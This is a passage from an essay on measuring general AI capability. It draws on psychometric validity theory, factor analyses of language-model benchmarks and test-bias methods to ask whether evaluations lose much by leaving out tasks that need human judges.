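Messick points out that realistic tasks take so long that an evaluator can run only a few, and a few tasks cover little of what the test is meant to measure. A test made of ten long consulting projects might represent general capability worse than a broad exam does, even though each project is more like real work than any exam question. This is a good reason to include many short scorable tasks, but not to include only those, since a hundred more chemistry questions would not measure how well a system gives advice.

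### Does general capability have to exist?

The Dutch psychologist Denny Borsboom thinks most of this tradition confuses validity with the work of checking for it. In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden say a test is valid for an attribute if just two conditions hold: the attribute exists, and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer meets both conditions, because temperature exists and a rise in temperature makes the mercury expand.

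Borsboom's doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, contains an earlier version of the argument and explains his objection to networks. Suppose a theory holds that intelligence goes with more general knowledge and less crime. The data match the theory if IQ scores correlate 0.5 with a knowledge test and −0.4 with months spent in prison. But many other attributes, perhaps including years of schooling, would fit that description. A physicist's network may be specific enough to pick out one attribute, but psychologists have only what Borsboom calls "nomological sketchwork".

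On this view, a measure is either valid or not, and its reliability has no direct bearing on its validity. So neither supporters nor opponents of exclusion can show whether a measure is valid by counting how often judges agree.

A test made entirely of scorable tasks can be a valid measure of general capability if AI systems have such an attribute and differences in it produce differences in their scores. This is probably the best support that exclusion gets from validity theory, but both conditions need strong evidence. If AI systems have no such attribute, no test of it is valid, and dropping the judged tasks won't help. Even a large gap between two systems' scores need not come from a difference between the models, because the software around a model can change its results a great deal, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. A good statistical fit isn't enough evidence either, since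 Wood showed in 1978 that coin tosses, with heads marked as right answers and tails as wrong ones, produce data that perfectly fit a standard model of ability.

For language models, Freiesleben (2026) prefers Cronbach and Meehl's approach to Borsboom's (*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*). Researchers who look inside models have found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or the location of Paris, but nothing that clearly corresponds to general reasoning. Waiting for such a discovery would mean giving up talk of capabilities that people find useful. Freiesleben also thinks that nomological networks may work better for AI than they have for people, because researchers can easily run another benchmark on the same model, while psychologists struggle to give the same volunteers dozens of tests.

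Freiesleben recommends that researchers start with the network, writing down which tasks make up a capability such as reasoning and how it should relate to other capabilities, such as working memory. They then build a benchmark for each task and check whether scores across many models show the predicted correlations. If they don't, either the benchmarks or the network must change, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first. Writing the network before the tests guards against underrepresentation, because researchers can see which parts of the construct have no test.

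If researchers add whichever benchmarks are easiest to run, the network will still fill up with scorable tasks, because a benchmark is easy to run mainly when a program can mark it. Psychology also offers few practical examples of the method. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify validity with networks, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

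### A cause of the scores or a sum of them

Whether a construct causes its indicators or is made up of them matters to anyone who wants to drop tasks. *Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) contrasts these two kinds of construct. A reflective construct, such as dominance, causes the answers that measure it. Dominant people tend to agree that they would make good military leaders and that they try to control others. A formative construct, such as socioeconomic status, is made up of its indicators. Researchers calculate socioeconomic status from income, education and neighbourhood, so a pay rise increases a person's status, not the other way round.

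A psychologist can delete a question about military leaders from a dominance questionnaire and still measure dominance, because the remaining answers have the same cause, though the score may be less reliable. But a sociologist who deletes income from socioeconomic status is measuring something else. Franke, Preacher and Rigdon (2008) make this distinction and quote Kenneth Bollen and Richard Lennox's earlier warning that, for formative constructs such as socioeconomic status, "omitting an indicator is omitting a part of the construct".

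Definitions of AGI differ in whether they describe an underlying ability or a total across tasks. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills, which could cause success at many tasks. If it does, coloured-grid puzzles can measure it as well as novel-writing can, provided that performance on both depends on it equally. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work", which is a total that includes management, so a measure without management covers a smaller total. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is also a sum, so removing environments changes the quantity even if nobody had a good way to score them. Hendrycks and colleagues combine the two ideas, since they take their ten domains from a theory about what underlies people's test scores and then add up the points.

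How much exclusion distorts a total depends on how closely its parts go together. Suppose general capability is the sum of two equal halves, ability at scorable work and ability at judged work, and let r be the correlation between them across AI systems. An evaluator who measures the scorable half without any error, and ignores the other half, gets scores that correlate with the total at

√((1 + r) / 2)

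More scorable tasks can't improve this figure, because the test already has no error. Now suppose the evaluator adds an imperfect measure of the judged half, with equal weight. The combined test matches the scorable one when the judged scores have a reliability of

1 / (3 − 2r)

and beats it when their reliability is higher. The last column of the table uses the Spearman-Brown formula to show how many judges would be enough if each had a reliability of 0.40, the figure used earlier for a poor exam marker.

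| Correlation between the halves | Perfect scorable test's correlation with the total | Reliability needed for judged scores | Judges needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 8 |

One poor judge is better than none when the halves are only loosely related. If they are almost the same ability, the evaluator needs a panel of eight to gain anything, and might reasonably decide against using one. The calculation assumes that the judges share no bias.

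### Emotional intelligence: a test with two answer keys

When psychologists began to test emotional intelligence, the ability to recognise emotions and reason about them, they disagreed about how to score the answers. In 1999 John Mayer, David Caruso and Peter Salovey published a test with 12 kinds of task. In one, people looked at a photograph of a face and rated how much happiness it showed. No measurement of the face could settle the right answer, so the researchers tried several scoring methods. Consensus scoring gave each answer credit equal to the share of people who had chosen it, so if 56% of the sample saw moderate happiness in a face, that answer earned 0.56 of a point. Expert scoring treated the answers chosen by two of the three researchers as correct.

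The test as a whole had a reliability of 0.96, which is excellent for any exam. But in 2001 Richard Roberts, Moshe Zeidner and Gerald Matthews found that general emotional intelligence scores based on the two keys correlated only 0.26, so a person could look gifted under one key and ordinary under the other. They called this perhaps the most severe difficulty with the test and thought researchers would have to discard one of the keys. They also found low reliability in some of the tasks that should matter most for social life, such as managing other people's feelings. They suggested that the test might measure conformity if the right answer is just the popular one.

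The test's creators, Mayer, Salovey and colleagues, replied the same year in *Emotional Intelligence as a Standard Intelligence*. They pointed out that the 0.26 came from scores the critics had transformed statistically. The simpler total scores correlated 0.48, and most of the disagreement came from the tasks on perceiving emotions, where the two keys had almost nothing in common. They also admitted that two experts were too few. For a revised test, they asked 21 members of an international society of emotion researchers to answer the questions and built the expert key from those answers. When they scored more than 2,000 people with both keys, the two sets of scores correlated 0.98.

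They added that conventional intelligence tests also rely on judgement. The Wechsler scale, a standard intelligence test for adults, has sections where many answers are acceptable. Its developers had two people sort the responses into groups and resolve their differences, then decided as a team whether each group should score 0, 1 or 2 points. A rule that admitted only tasks with a single objective answer key would exclude these sections.

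The 0.98 is strong evidence against the complaint that the keys disagree, and it shows that a task can appear to lack agreed scoring simply because the panel is too small. It doesn't rule out the charge that the scoring rewards conformity. A person who recognizes a false smile that most people and most experts take for happiness loses marks under both keys. In a rejoinder, *Slow Down, You Move Too Fast*, the critics acknowledged that the keys had converged but maintained that scoring was still a problem. Emotion Researcher's *Emotional Intelligence* lists later studies that suggest flaws in the revised test and the theory behind it.

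In 2014, Carolyn MacCann and colleagues examined how emotional intelligence relates to other mental abilities, an approach closer to Cronbach and Meehl's than arguing about the key. They found that it fits among the broad factors of intelligence, alongside abilities such as fluid reasoning. If they are right, a psychologist who had excluded emotional intelligence in 2001 because the keys disagreed would have cut out a part of intelligence. Their result doesn't show that the same holds for AI. Freiesleben's sample network for language models includes the hypothesis that emotional intelligence is unrelated to reasoning, and researchers can check this only by testing both.

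### How easy scoring changes what people work on

A gap in a test can also affect which abilities people try to develop. Norman Frederiksen, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, argued in the journal article *The Real Test Bias* (1984) that easily scored formats push ill-structured problems, in which part of the work is deciding what the problem is, out of both testing and teaching. He had made much of the case in a 1981 research report with the same main title. The bias that worried him was in what schools teach, rather than the unfairness to some group of students that people usually mean by test bias.

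Governments hold schools accountable for test results, so schools try to raise them. Multiple-choice tests are cheap to mark, and by 1981 they had "virtually driven out" tests that required students to produce their own answers. Teachers then spend less time on whatever the remaining tests don't measure. Frederiksen reported that test format makes little difference for basic skills but matters for complex problem-solving. He thought that conventional formats encouraged teachers to build students' knowledge and discouraged teaching that might improve their ability to reason about new problems.

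By 1988 several major reviews had found that testing influences teaching and the curriculum. Some people saw this as an opportunity, including the education researcher James Popham, who proposed in 1987 that schools deliberately use tests to drive instruction. Doing so makes the contents of the test even more important. The Advanced Placement results are a reason for caution, since the written answers added little to the multiple-choice scores. To address the cost of better tests, Frederiksen proposed using them in lessons, where they would also give students practice and feedback.

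AI developers are under a similar pressure, because customers, investors and journalists compare models by their benchmark scores. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) shows how far easy scoring already dominated those benchmarks. Twenty-nine specialists reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. The benchmarks all date from 2024 or earlier, before GDPval and the Remote Labor Index.

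| Feature | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Use exact matching with a correct answer for at least part of the score | 81.3% |
| Use exact matching alone | 40.7% |
| Use an AI model as a judge for at least part of the score | 17.1% |
| Use human ratings for at least part of the score | 13.0% |
| Use human ratings alone | 1.8% |
| Give some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 27% included questions chosen because they were readily available. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's results on them are a poor guide to how it handles larger numbers. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a set format, and following the format can itself be difficult for a model.

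These figures also depend on reviewers' judgment. When a second specialist reviewed 46 of the papers, the average chance-corrected agreement was 0.52, which is only moderate. That is too low to judge reliably whether one particular benchmark is valid, but reviewers' disagreements are unlikely to explain differences as large as the one between 81% and 13%. The review doesn't show why researchers chose exact matching, which is the right choice for some constructs, such as arithmetic. But 22% of the papers did not define what they were measuring, and without a definition nobody can tell what a benchmark has left out.

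### Can a definition be wrong?

Supporters of exclusion can reply that a definition is a decision to use a word in a certain way, so it can't be false. If a company says that by "AGI" it means a system that scores 100% on a published list of scorable tasks, nobody can show that it has misdescribed AGI. Two companies could write that definition into a contract and never argue about whether a system had met it. An openly narrow definition also follows the advice of Bean and colleagues, who recommend that researchers define what they are measuring and acknowledge which aspects they exclude.

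The reply is correct about the definition. Cronbach and Meehl would have agreed. They said that if someone reports only that a test correlates 0.50 with sweaty palms, it makes no sense to ask for another interpretation, since "no interpretation has been made". They also wrote that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences", so questions of validity begin when someone says what the score means.

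People go wrong when they draw conclusions about all cognitive work from a definition that covers only part of it. Suppose the company's model scores 100%, and the company calls it an AGI. A newspaper then reports that an AGI can do any mental work a person can, and a hospital trust decides that it no longer needs managers. The company's statement was true by its own definition, but the newspaper made a claim about the world, and the test provided no evidence for the part about management. The argument seems to work only because the company and the newspaper used "AGI" to mean different things.

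Stipulated definitions cause little trouble when everyone remembers that they are stipulated. A law can define an adult as anyone aged 18 or over, and few employers take this to mean that all 18-year-olds have good judgement. With AGI, it is much easier to forget that the definition is stipulated. Freiesleben notes that people understand words like "reasoning" as they would when talking about another person, and assume that related abilities come with it. People can easily make the same assumption about "general" and "intelligence", and companies have a commercial reason not to correct it. A more technical name, of the kind Boring wanted for intelligence, would avoid most of this confusion.

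Anyone who wants to keep the name, and the conclusions people draw from it, still has to assume that little is lost by leaving out the judged tasks. This is premise 4 of the case for exclusion, and no definition can settle whether it is true.

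## Whether generality is one factor

An argument from psychology supports something like premise 4, the assumption that leaving out the judged tasks loses little. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests had little in common. He proposed that a single general ability, which he called g, contributed to all of them. If he was right, it hardly matters which tests an examiner uses to measure g, as long as they are numerous and varied. Spearman later called this the "indifference of the indicator". If it holds for AI systems, an evaluator could measure general ability with proofs and programs and leave out novels and business plans.

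### From a table of correlations to a factor

Psychologists look for such abilities with factor analysis, which starts from the correlations between tests. Here are some invented results for four tests taken by a large group of people:

| | Number puzzles | Shape rotation | Memory span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Number puzzles | | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Shape rotation | | | 0.42 |

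Suppose the tests have only one factor in common. Each test then has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor, and the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. Nobody can observe the factor, but an examiner can work out the loadings. The square of vocabulary's loading equals the product of its correlations with two other tests, divided by the correlation between those two: 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81. Vocabulary therefore has a loading of 0.9. The same method gives 0.8 for number puzzles, 0.7 for shape rotation and 0.6 for memory span.

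The one-factor theory requires every choice of the two other tests to give the same answer, so it could have failed here. If shape rotation and memory span had correlated 0.70 instead of 0.42, using that pair would have given 0.49 instead of 0.81, and the examiner would have needed a second factor for whatever else those two tests share. Real tables never fit exactly, so researchers need a rule for when to stop adding factors. Under a common rule, parallel analysis, they keep a factor only if it accounts for more variation than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size.

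A squared loading is the share of a test's variation that the factor accounts for. In this example the average is about 58%. A related method, principal component analysis, gives 67% for the same table because it also counts some of the variation unique to each test. Other researchers report the share of common variance, which is the variation that tests have in common. That share is 100% here because there is only one factor. Studies of AI use all three kinds of percentage, so comparing their figures directly is risky.

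In the example, the indifference of the indicator holds only for measuring the factor. The sum of all four scores correlates 0.92 with the factor, and so does the sum of vocabulary and number puzzles alone. An examiner who wants to measure the factor can therefore drop the other two tests without losing accuracy. But the two-test score correlates only 0.55 with memory span, so a restaurant that wants waiters who can remember orders should still test their memory.

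### Why people's test scores go together

Spearman's observation has held up very well. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component of a set of human mental tests typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores, and that general factors from independently designed sets of tests correlate above 0.95. The second figure very strongly supports the indifference of the indicator. The general factor also predicts school results and job performance.

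The cause of the correlations is much less clear. Krakauer distinguishes "psychometric g", the statistical pattern, from "psychological g", a single mental capacity that produces it. Spearman believed this capacity existed and thought of it as mental energy. The American psychologist Louis Thurstone argued in 1938 that a single factor hides several primary abilities, such as verbal comprehension and spatial skill. But Thurstone's abilities also correlated with one another, so psychologists settled on a hierarchy. Hendrycks and colleagues took the ten domains of their AGI definition from one such hierarchy, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. It has narrow skills at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning and knowledge above them, and, in John Carroll's version, g at the top.

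Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear without any general ability. Suppose the mind contains 1,000 small, independent elements, which Thomson called bonds, and each test draws on 500 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 250 bonds, so their scores will have a correlation of about 250/500, or 0.5. Factor analysis would then find a strong general factor, although nothing in the mind corresponds to it.

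Mutualism, the theory that abilities help each other develop, can also explain positive correlations without a single cause. So can process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016. On their account, many tests require the same few processes for controlling attention and keeping information in mind, while each test also requires processes of its own. A person who is weak in the shared processes therefore does badly on many tests.

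All these theories can explain the correlations among existing tests, so the correlations can't show which is right. The theories differ more in their predictions about new kinds of tasks. If one capacity drives all mental performance, a task that nobody has tested should depend on it too. On Thomson's theory, a new task's correlation with existing tests depends on which bonds they share, and will be zero if they share none. An evaluator who finds a general factor among scorable tasks and concludes that judged tasks share it is assuming something close to Spearman's theory.

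Other causes are possible in AI systems. Krakauer mentions that language models share a basic design and much of their training text, and that developers build each model to improve on earlier ones.

### Language models on a single scale

The first two studies to apply factor analysis to language models reached different results. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models and found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Their factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards, which they attributed to the small sample. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models and found an average correlation of 0.73 and a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation. They thought this factor was better described as achievement than as intelligence, because the tests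 seemed to depend on acquired knowledge. The *ADELE technical blog*, from a project that rates what AI test questions demand, attributes such disagreements to studies that don't meet the preconditions of factor analysis, including a wide enough variety of tests.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) used a much larger sample: 4,395 models on 19 groups of multiple-choice questions, such as logic puzzles, film recommendations and sarcasm detection. The average correlation between groups was 0.64, although pairs ranged from 0.11 to 0.93, and the first of five factors accounted for 72% of the common variance. Larger models did better on most tasks, and when Kearns controlled for size, the average correlation fell to 0.48.

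Kearns also built a model in which size influences the factors and scores follow an S-shaped curve. The dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors carried 41%, 36% and 14%. The curve, rather than size, caused almost all of this change, since a version with the curve but without size gave 41%, 37% and 14%. So how dominant the first factor looks can depend on how researchers scale the scores.

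A sample of 4,395 models also provides less evidence than its size suggests. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed answers to individual questions from the same leaderboard and warn that many entries are modified copies of a few base models. Treating them as independent makes results look more precise than they are. Hardy and colleagues preferred a structure with one general factor plus a separate factor for each of the six benchmarks. When they ranked models by the general factor instead of the leaderboard average, only one of the models in the top 1% stayed there, although the broader order changed much less.

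More recent data still show strong correlations between benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the total variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The median was only slightly lower for benchmarks in different categories (0.68) than for those in the same category (0.79).

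Epoch uses these correlations to justify the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single number for general capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the approach. In its S-shaped form, the statistical model assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores together. The models don't all have to take the same tests, since those that took two benchmarks connect the two scales. This lets Epoch compare models released years apart, even after the newer ones have reached the top of the older benchmarks.

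The index can't show that capability has only one dimension, because the calculation would produce one number per model even if there were two unrelated abilities. A separate Epoch AI analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, found one large component and a second that was borderline significant. Models that scored high on the second, named after Anthropic's Claude models, were good at working as agents but weak at vision and perhaps mathematics. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Epoch AI was adding seven more benchmarks to the index. New benchmarks broaden the index, but judged tasks can affect it only if someone has turned them into a benchmark.

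### When every ability improves at once

Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, and this alone can make two unrelated abilities correlate. Suppose a model's ability to prove theorems and its ability to give advice are each the sum of a trend that depends on release date, which is the same for both, and an independent part. Across all models, the trend has a variance of 4 and each independent part has a variance of 1. Each ability then has a variance of 5, and the covariance between them is 4, so the correlation is 0.8.

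Among models released on the same date, the trend is constant and only the independent parts vary, so the correlation is zero. Theorem scores would be a good guide to whether a 2026 model gives better advice than a 2023 model, but they would not help a buyer choose between two models released this week.

The correlation therefore depends heavily on the period a study covers. If the sample covered a shorter period, so that the trend had a variance of only 1, the correlation would be 0.5. Epoch AI similarly warns that its own correlations are higher for benchmarks with sparse data spread over many years, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

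The trend in the example is real, since newer models do give better advice. But developers might have improved theorem-proving and advice by quite different methods, so the two might not keep improving together.

Real benchmarks are far from the extreme case in the example. Krakauer analysed 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, and the first component accounted for 90% of the variation. After he removed the linear trend with release date, it still accounted for 77%. Models that did unusually well on one benchmark for their release date usually did well on the others too. However, 19 models are too few to estimate the size of the drop precisely.

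### One dominant factor, but more than one useful number

The most careful recent test is Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which examines whether benchmarks of economically valuable work measure anything that other benchmarks don't. Zhu set four hypotheses with numerical thresholds before analysing the scores that Artificial Analysis had published by 6 July 2026. The sample covered twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning or effort setting. Four of the benchmarks were economic: GDPval, two tests of agents that use tools to serve customers (one of them in banking), and a test of command-line work. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

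All the benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. Parallel analysis kept only one factor because the second component was smaller than its counterpart in random data. When Zhu extracted three factors to see how they would share the common variance, the first accounted for 74.5% of it.

Release date accounted for about half the variation in that first factor. Adjusting every benchmark for date reduced the factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 percentage points just missed the threshold of 15 that Zhu had set, so Zhu reported the hypothesis as not met. The uncertainty matters more than the near miss, because the 95% interval for the drop ran from −5.3 to +32.7 points. The adjustment might have had no effect or removed nearly half of the factor's share. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each of the 89 base models, the drop was 24.1 points.

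Even after the adjustment, parallel analysis kept one factor, so the economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor. They grouped together when Zhu extracted three factors, but no rule for choosing the number of factors supported using three, and the estimates were imprecise. The number of factors depends on the rule. Zhu cites a 2026 study that used a more permissive rule and found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks.

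Zhu then ran a different test, using a statistical model to predict scores on each economic benchmark from scores on the other eleven benchmarks. One version of the model used a single index, the average of the eleven scores, and another used three factors. Zhu tested both versions on configurations that had not been used to fit them.

| Predictor | Variation in economic scores explained |
|---|---|
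| Release timing and model scale | 46% |
| Single index | 77% |
| Three factors | 81% |

Three factors reduced the average squared error by 0.037 in ridge regression, a form of linear regression that limits extreme coefficients, with each benchmark scaled to a variance of 1. The improvement was small but unlikely to be due to chance (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). It held on three of the four economic benchmarks, but the interval for the fourth, one of the customer-service tests, included zero. Another linear method gave almost the same result.

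Two methods based on decision trees, which divide models into groups by a series of thresholds, gave the opposite result. Using three factors instead of the single index increased the squared error by 0.23 with one method and 0.18 with the other. The tree methods also predicted worse than ridge regression when they had only the single index, and they may have had too few cases to learn from. Their poor performance makes the linear result more credible, but it would be more convincing if all the methods agreed.

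A single factor can dominate a set of benchmarks even when several factors together predict the scores better. Three factors had a slightly larger advantage over one on the eight non-economic benchmarks than on the four economic ones, which suggests that the extra information is spread across the whole set.

Researchers have also looked for specialised skills beyond the general factor. When Krakauer subtracted the first component from the five benchmarks, most of the remaining correlations were negative, which he takes as evidence of specialisation. However, the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. If five benchmarks load about equally on the component, each model's remainders add up to roughly zero, so a high remainder on one benchmark must be offset by low ones on others. The remaining correlations would average about −0.25 even without any real trade-off between skills, and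 Krakauer's averaged −0.24.

*A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) avoids this problem by estimating general capability from nine other benchmarks. The main component of its physical benchmarks, which test skills such as spatial reasoning, had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the main component of those nine. This strongly supports the indifference of the indicator. But there was almost no correlation between two of the physical benchmarks, one on reasoning about space in videos and one on comparing images, and the correlation fell to −0.36 among models of equal general capability. A general score would therefore be a poor guide to which of those two skills a particular model has.

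### Whether judged tasks share the factor

Almost all of this evidence comes from scorable tasks. A strong factor among answer-key benchmarks shows that an evaluator could drop some of them, which is a different claim from premise 4. Zhu's prediction test doesn't settle premise 4 either. When Zhu held out one economic benchmark, the other three were still among the predictors, and Zhu acknowledges that withholding all four together would have been a sharper test. Three of the four are also scorable. For example, a program can check whether an agent has completed a banking task.

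GDPval is the exception, because its rating comes from comparisons between pieces of work. Zhu predicted 88% of the variation in GDPval ratings from the other benchmarks, which implies a correlation of about 0.94 between predicted and actual ratings. If all judged work were that predictable, excluding it would barely change comparisons between models. But GDPval covers self-contained tasks with clear instructions, and the predictors again included the other economic benchmarks. The models also had a range of release dates. And if the ratings came from AI graders, as other recent GDPval results did, part of the agreement may reflect AI graders' preferences.

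The broadest evidence on judged tasks comes from *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), which tested 83 models on 67 sets of creative tasks, ranging from brainstorming and scientific ideas to stories, metaphors and jokes. A single creativity factor accounted for 81.5% of the variation across six domains. A single factor also appeared when the analysis included only tasks scored by formulas, which suggests that the result was not solely due to the same AI judges applying the same tastes to every task.

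Overall creativity scores had a rank correlation of 0.77 with Artificial Analysis's general index. Their correlations with individual abilities were lower, at 0.62 for general knowledge, 0.55 for reasoning by analogy and 0.53 for mathematics. If the true correlation between scorable and judged work were 0.77, a perfect scorable test would have a correlation of 0.94 with a total made of two equal halves, by the earlier formulas. Adding the judged half would then improve the measure only with at least four judges, each with a reliability of 0.40. If the true correlation were 0.53, two such judges would be enough.

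The true figure could be higher or lower. Measurement error in the creativity scores would lower the correlation, while the release-date trend would raise it, since the models came out between 2024 and 2026. More importantly, an AI judge, rather than a human panel, scored the 67 sets of tasks. Beaty and colleagues trained it to reproduce the ratings of three other AI judges. On 718 short stories that people had also rated, its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the human ones. On a five-point scale, it rated GPT-4's stories half a point higher than those written by people, although the human raters liked both equally.

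Beaty and colleagues also gave five creative tasks to 201 people and 80 language models. Scores on the tasks were more strongly correlated among the models than among the people. An evaluator therefore can't assume the general factor is the same size in AI as in people. Here, that assumption would have led to an underestimate of how strongly the models' abilities are correlated.

Premise 4 looks fairly plausible for ranking models of different generations, and much less certain for comparing models released at about the same time. It is weaker still as a defence of an AGI pass mark, because correlations don't depend on how high the scores are. If every model scored half as well on judged tasks as on scorable ones, the correlation would be perfect, but a model with 98% on the scorable tasks would have only 49% on the judged ones. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier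 but completed only about a fifth of the Remote Labor Index projects to an acceptable standard. Even if those two scores were perfectly correlated across models, nobody could infer from the first alone that Astra was ready to do the second kind of work. An evaluator would have to test some models on judged tasks to find out what score on scorable tasks corresponds to acceptable work.

### Data that would test premise 4

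A direct test would need many models from different developers, released within a few months of one another. Each model would take a broad set of scorable tests and also produce several kinds of work to be judged, such as research proposals, business plans, fiction and advice. A separate panel of experienced people would mark each kind of work, so that one panel's tastes could not create a factor, and the markers would not know which model produced the work. Modified copies of the same base model would count as one case.

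Researchers would then try to predict the judged scores from the scorable ones alone. They would also have to correct for disagreement among the judges, using Spearman's formula for attenuation. If the observed correlation were 0.60, with reliabilities of 0.95 for the scorable tests and 0.70 for the judged ones, the corrected correlation would be 0.60 / √(0.95 × 0.70), or about 0.74. A corrected correlation above 0.9 for each kind of judged work would strongly support premise 4. If it were high for business plans and low for fiction, evaluators could reasonably drop business plans and keep fiction.

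The hardest part may be finding enough models. With 20 independent models and an observed correlation of 0.80, the 95% interval would run from about 0.55 to 0.92, so the loss from excluding these tasks could be serious or trivial. Sixty models would narrow the interval to between 0.69 and 0.88, but developers may not release that many independent models in a few months. Researchers could instead repeat the study with each new generation of models, paying the panels again each time, and combine the correlations from within each generation. This would keep the release-date trend out of the result.

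## Test bias: whether scorable tasks favour AI systems

Correlations among AI models can show whether the models that do best on scorable tasks also do best on judged ones, but not whether a score of 80 means the same thing for a model as for a person. The second question matters because most definitions of AGI compare AI systems with people. Psychologists treat it as a question of test bias, and have argued about it for decades because employers and universities use one test to choose among people from very different backgrounds.

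A test is biased when people use its scores to predict something else and the predictions are consistently wrong for one group. A difference in average scores is not enough to show bias. Men are taller than women on average, but this does not mean that tape measures favour men. If models outscore people on a mathematics exam, the simplest explanation is that they are better at mathematics.

### When the same score predicts different work

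*Test Bias* (Cleary, 1966; published as a journal article in 1968) gave this idea its standard form, now called predictive bias. A test is biased for a group if it consistently predicts too high or too low a result for its members on the outcome it was designed to predict. Cleary applied this definition to the SAT, an American university entrance exam, using the results of Black and white students at three racially integrated colleges. At two of them, the line relating scores to results did not differ significantly between the groups. At the third it did, and a shared line predicted better results for Black students than they went on to get, so by this definition the exam was slightly biased in their favour there.

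In a hypothetical case, people and AI models all take a battery of scorable tasks and do some judged work, with both marked out of 100. At each battery score, there are as many people as models.

| Score on the battery | People's average on judged work | Models' average on judged work | Prediction from one shared line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| 80 | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| 100 | 100 | 80 | 90 |

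The line fitted to people and models together predicts judged marks that are 10 points too high for models and 10 points too low for people. An evaluator with data only on people would overrate models even more, predicting a judged mark of 80 for a model that scored 80 on the battery, which is 20 points too high. If judged work needs a mark of 80 to be acceptable, the pass mark on the battery should be 80 for people and 100 for models.

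Small gaps of this kind can appear even when no question favours either group. Suppose the battery and the judged work measure exactly the same ability, on which people average 70 and models 50, and the battery's reliability within each group is 0.8. A high score is partly luck, so the best estimate of ability lies between the score and the group's average. At a score of 80, the estimate is 70 + 0.8 × 10 = 78 for a person and 50 + 0.8 × 30 = 74 for a model. Raising the reliability to 0.95 would shrink the gap from four points to one. If models averaged higher than people, the same effect would make a shared line underrate models. Measurement error alone is therefore a poor explanation for a gap of 20 points.

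### Bias in single questions and whole tests

Test makers also look for bias in individual questions. A question has differential item functioning if people of the same ability but from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. For example, an arithmetic problem about cricket scores might be harder for children who have never seen cricket than for children who have, even if they are equally good at arithmetic.

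AI benchmarks can have a lot of test bias. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared models' answers in English and other languages. On a set of school mathematics problems, an average of 48% of the questions tested functioned differently from their English versions. Across that benchmark and a second one, the chance of a correct answer on such questions shifted by about 38 percentage points. A model with an even chance in one language might have a chance of about 12% or 88% in another. The study compares languages, not people with machines, but it shows how much a question's difficulty can change when its content stays the same.

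A flagged question may still be a good one. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, trained language models to predict differential functioning from the wording of 42,180 school test questions. Many of the words they identified belonged to minor topics that the tests were meant to cover. If one group has had less practice with fractions, questions on fractions may be flagged, but a mathematics test should still include them.

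For whole tests, the corresponding requirement is measurement invariance. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) states it formally. Write x for the score, w for the attribute and v for the group. The test is invariant if

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

where F is the distribution of scores. In words, once you know how much of the attribute a test-taker has, knowing the group tells you nothing more about the likely score.

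Personality questionnaires fail this requirement badly when language models take them. According to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), three models that took a standard questionnaire tended to agree both with statements that indicate a trait and with statements that indicate its opposite. Even where their answers were consistent enough to look reliable, they lacked the five-factor pattern found in human answers. Ability tests may do better, but reliable scores among models would not be enough to show this.

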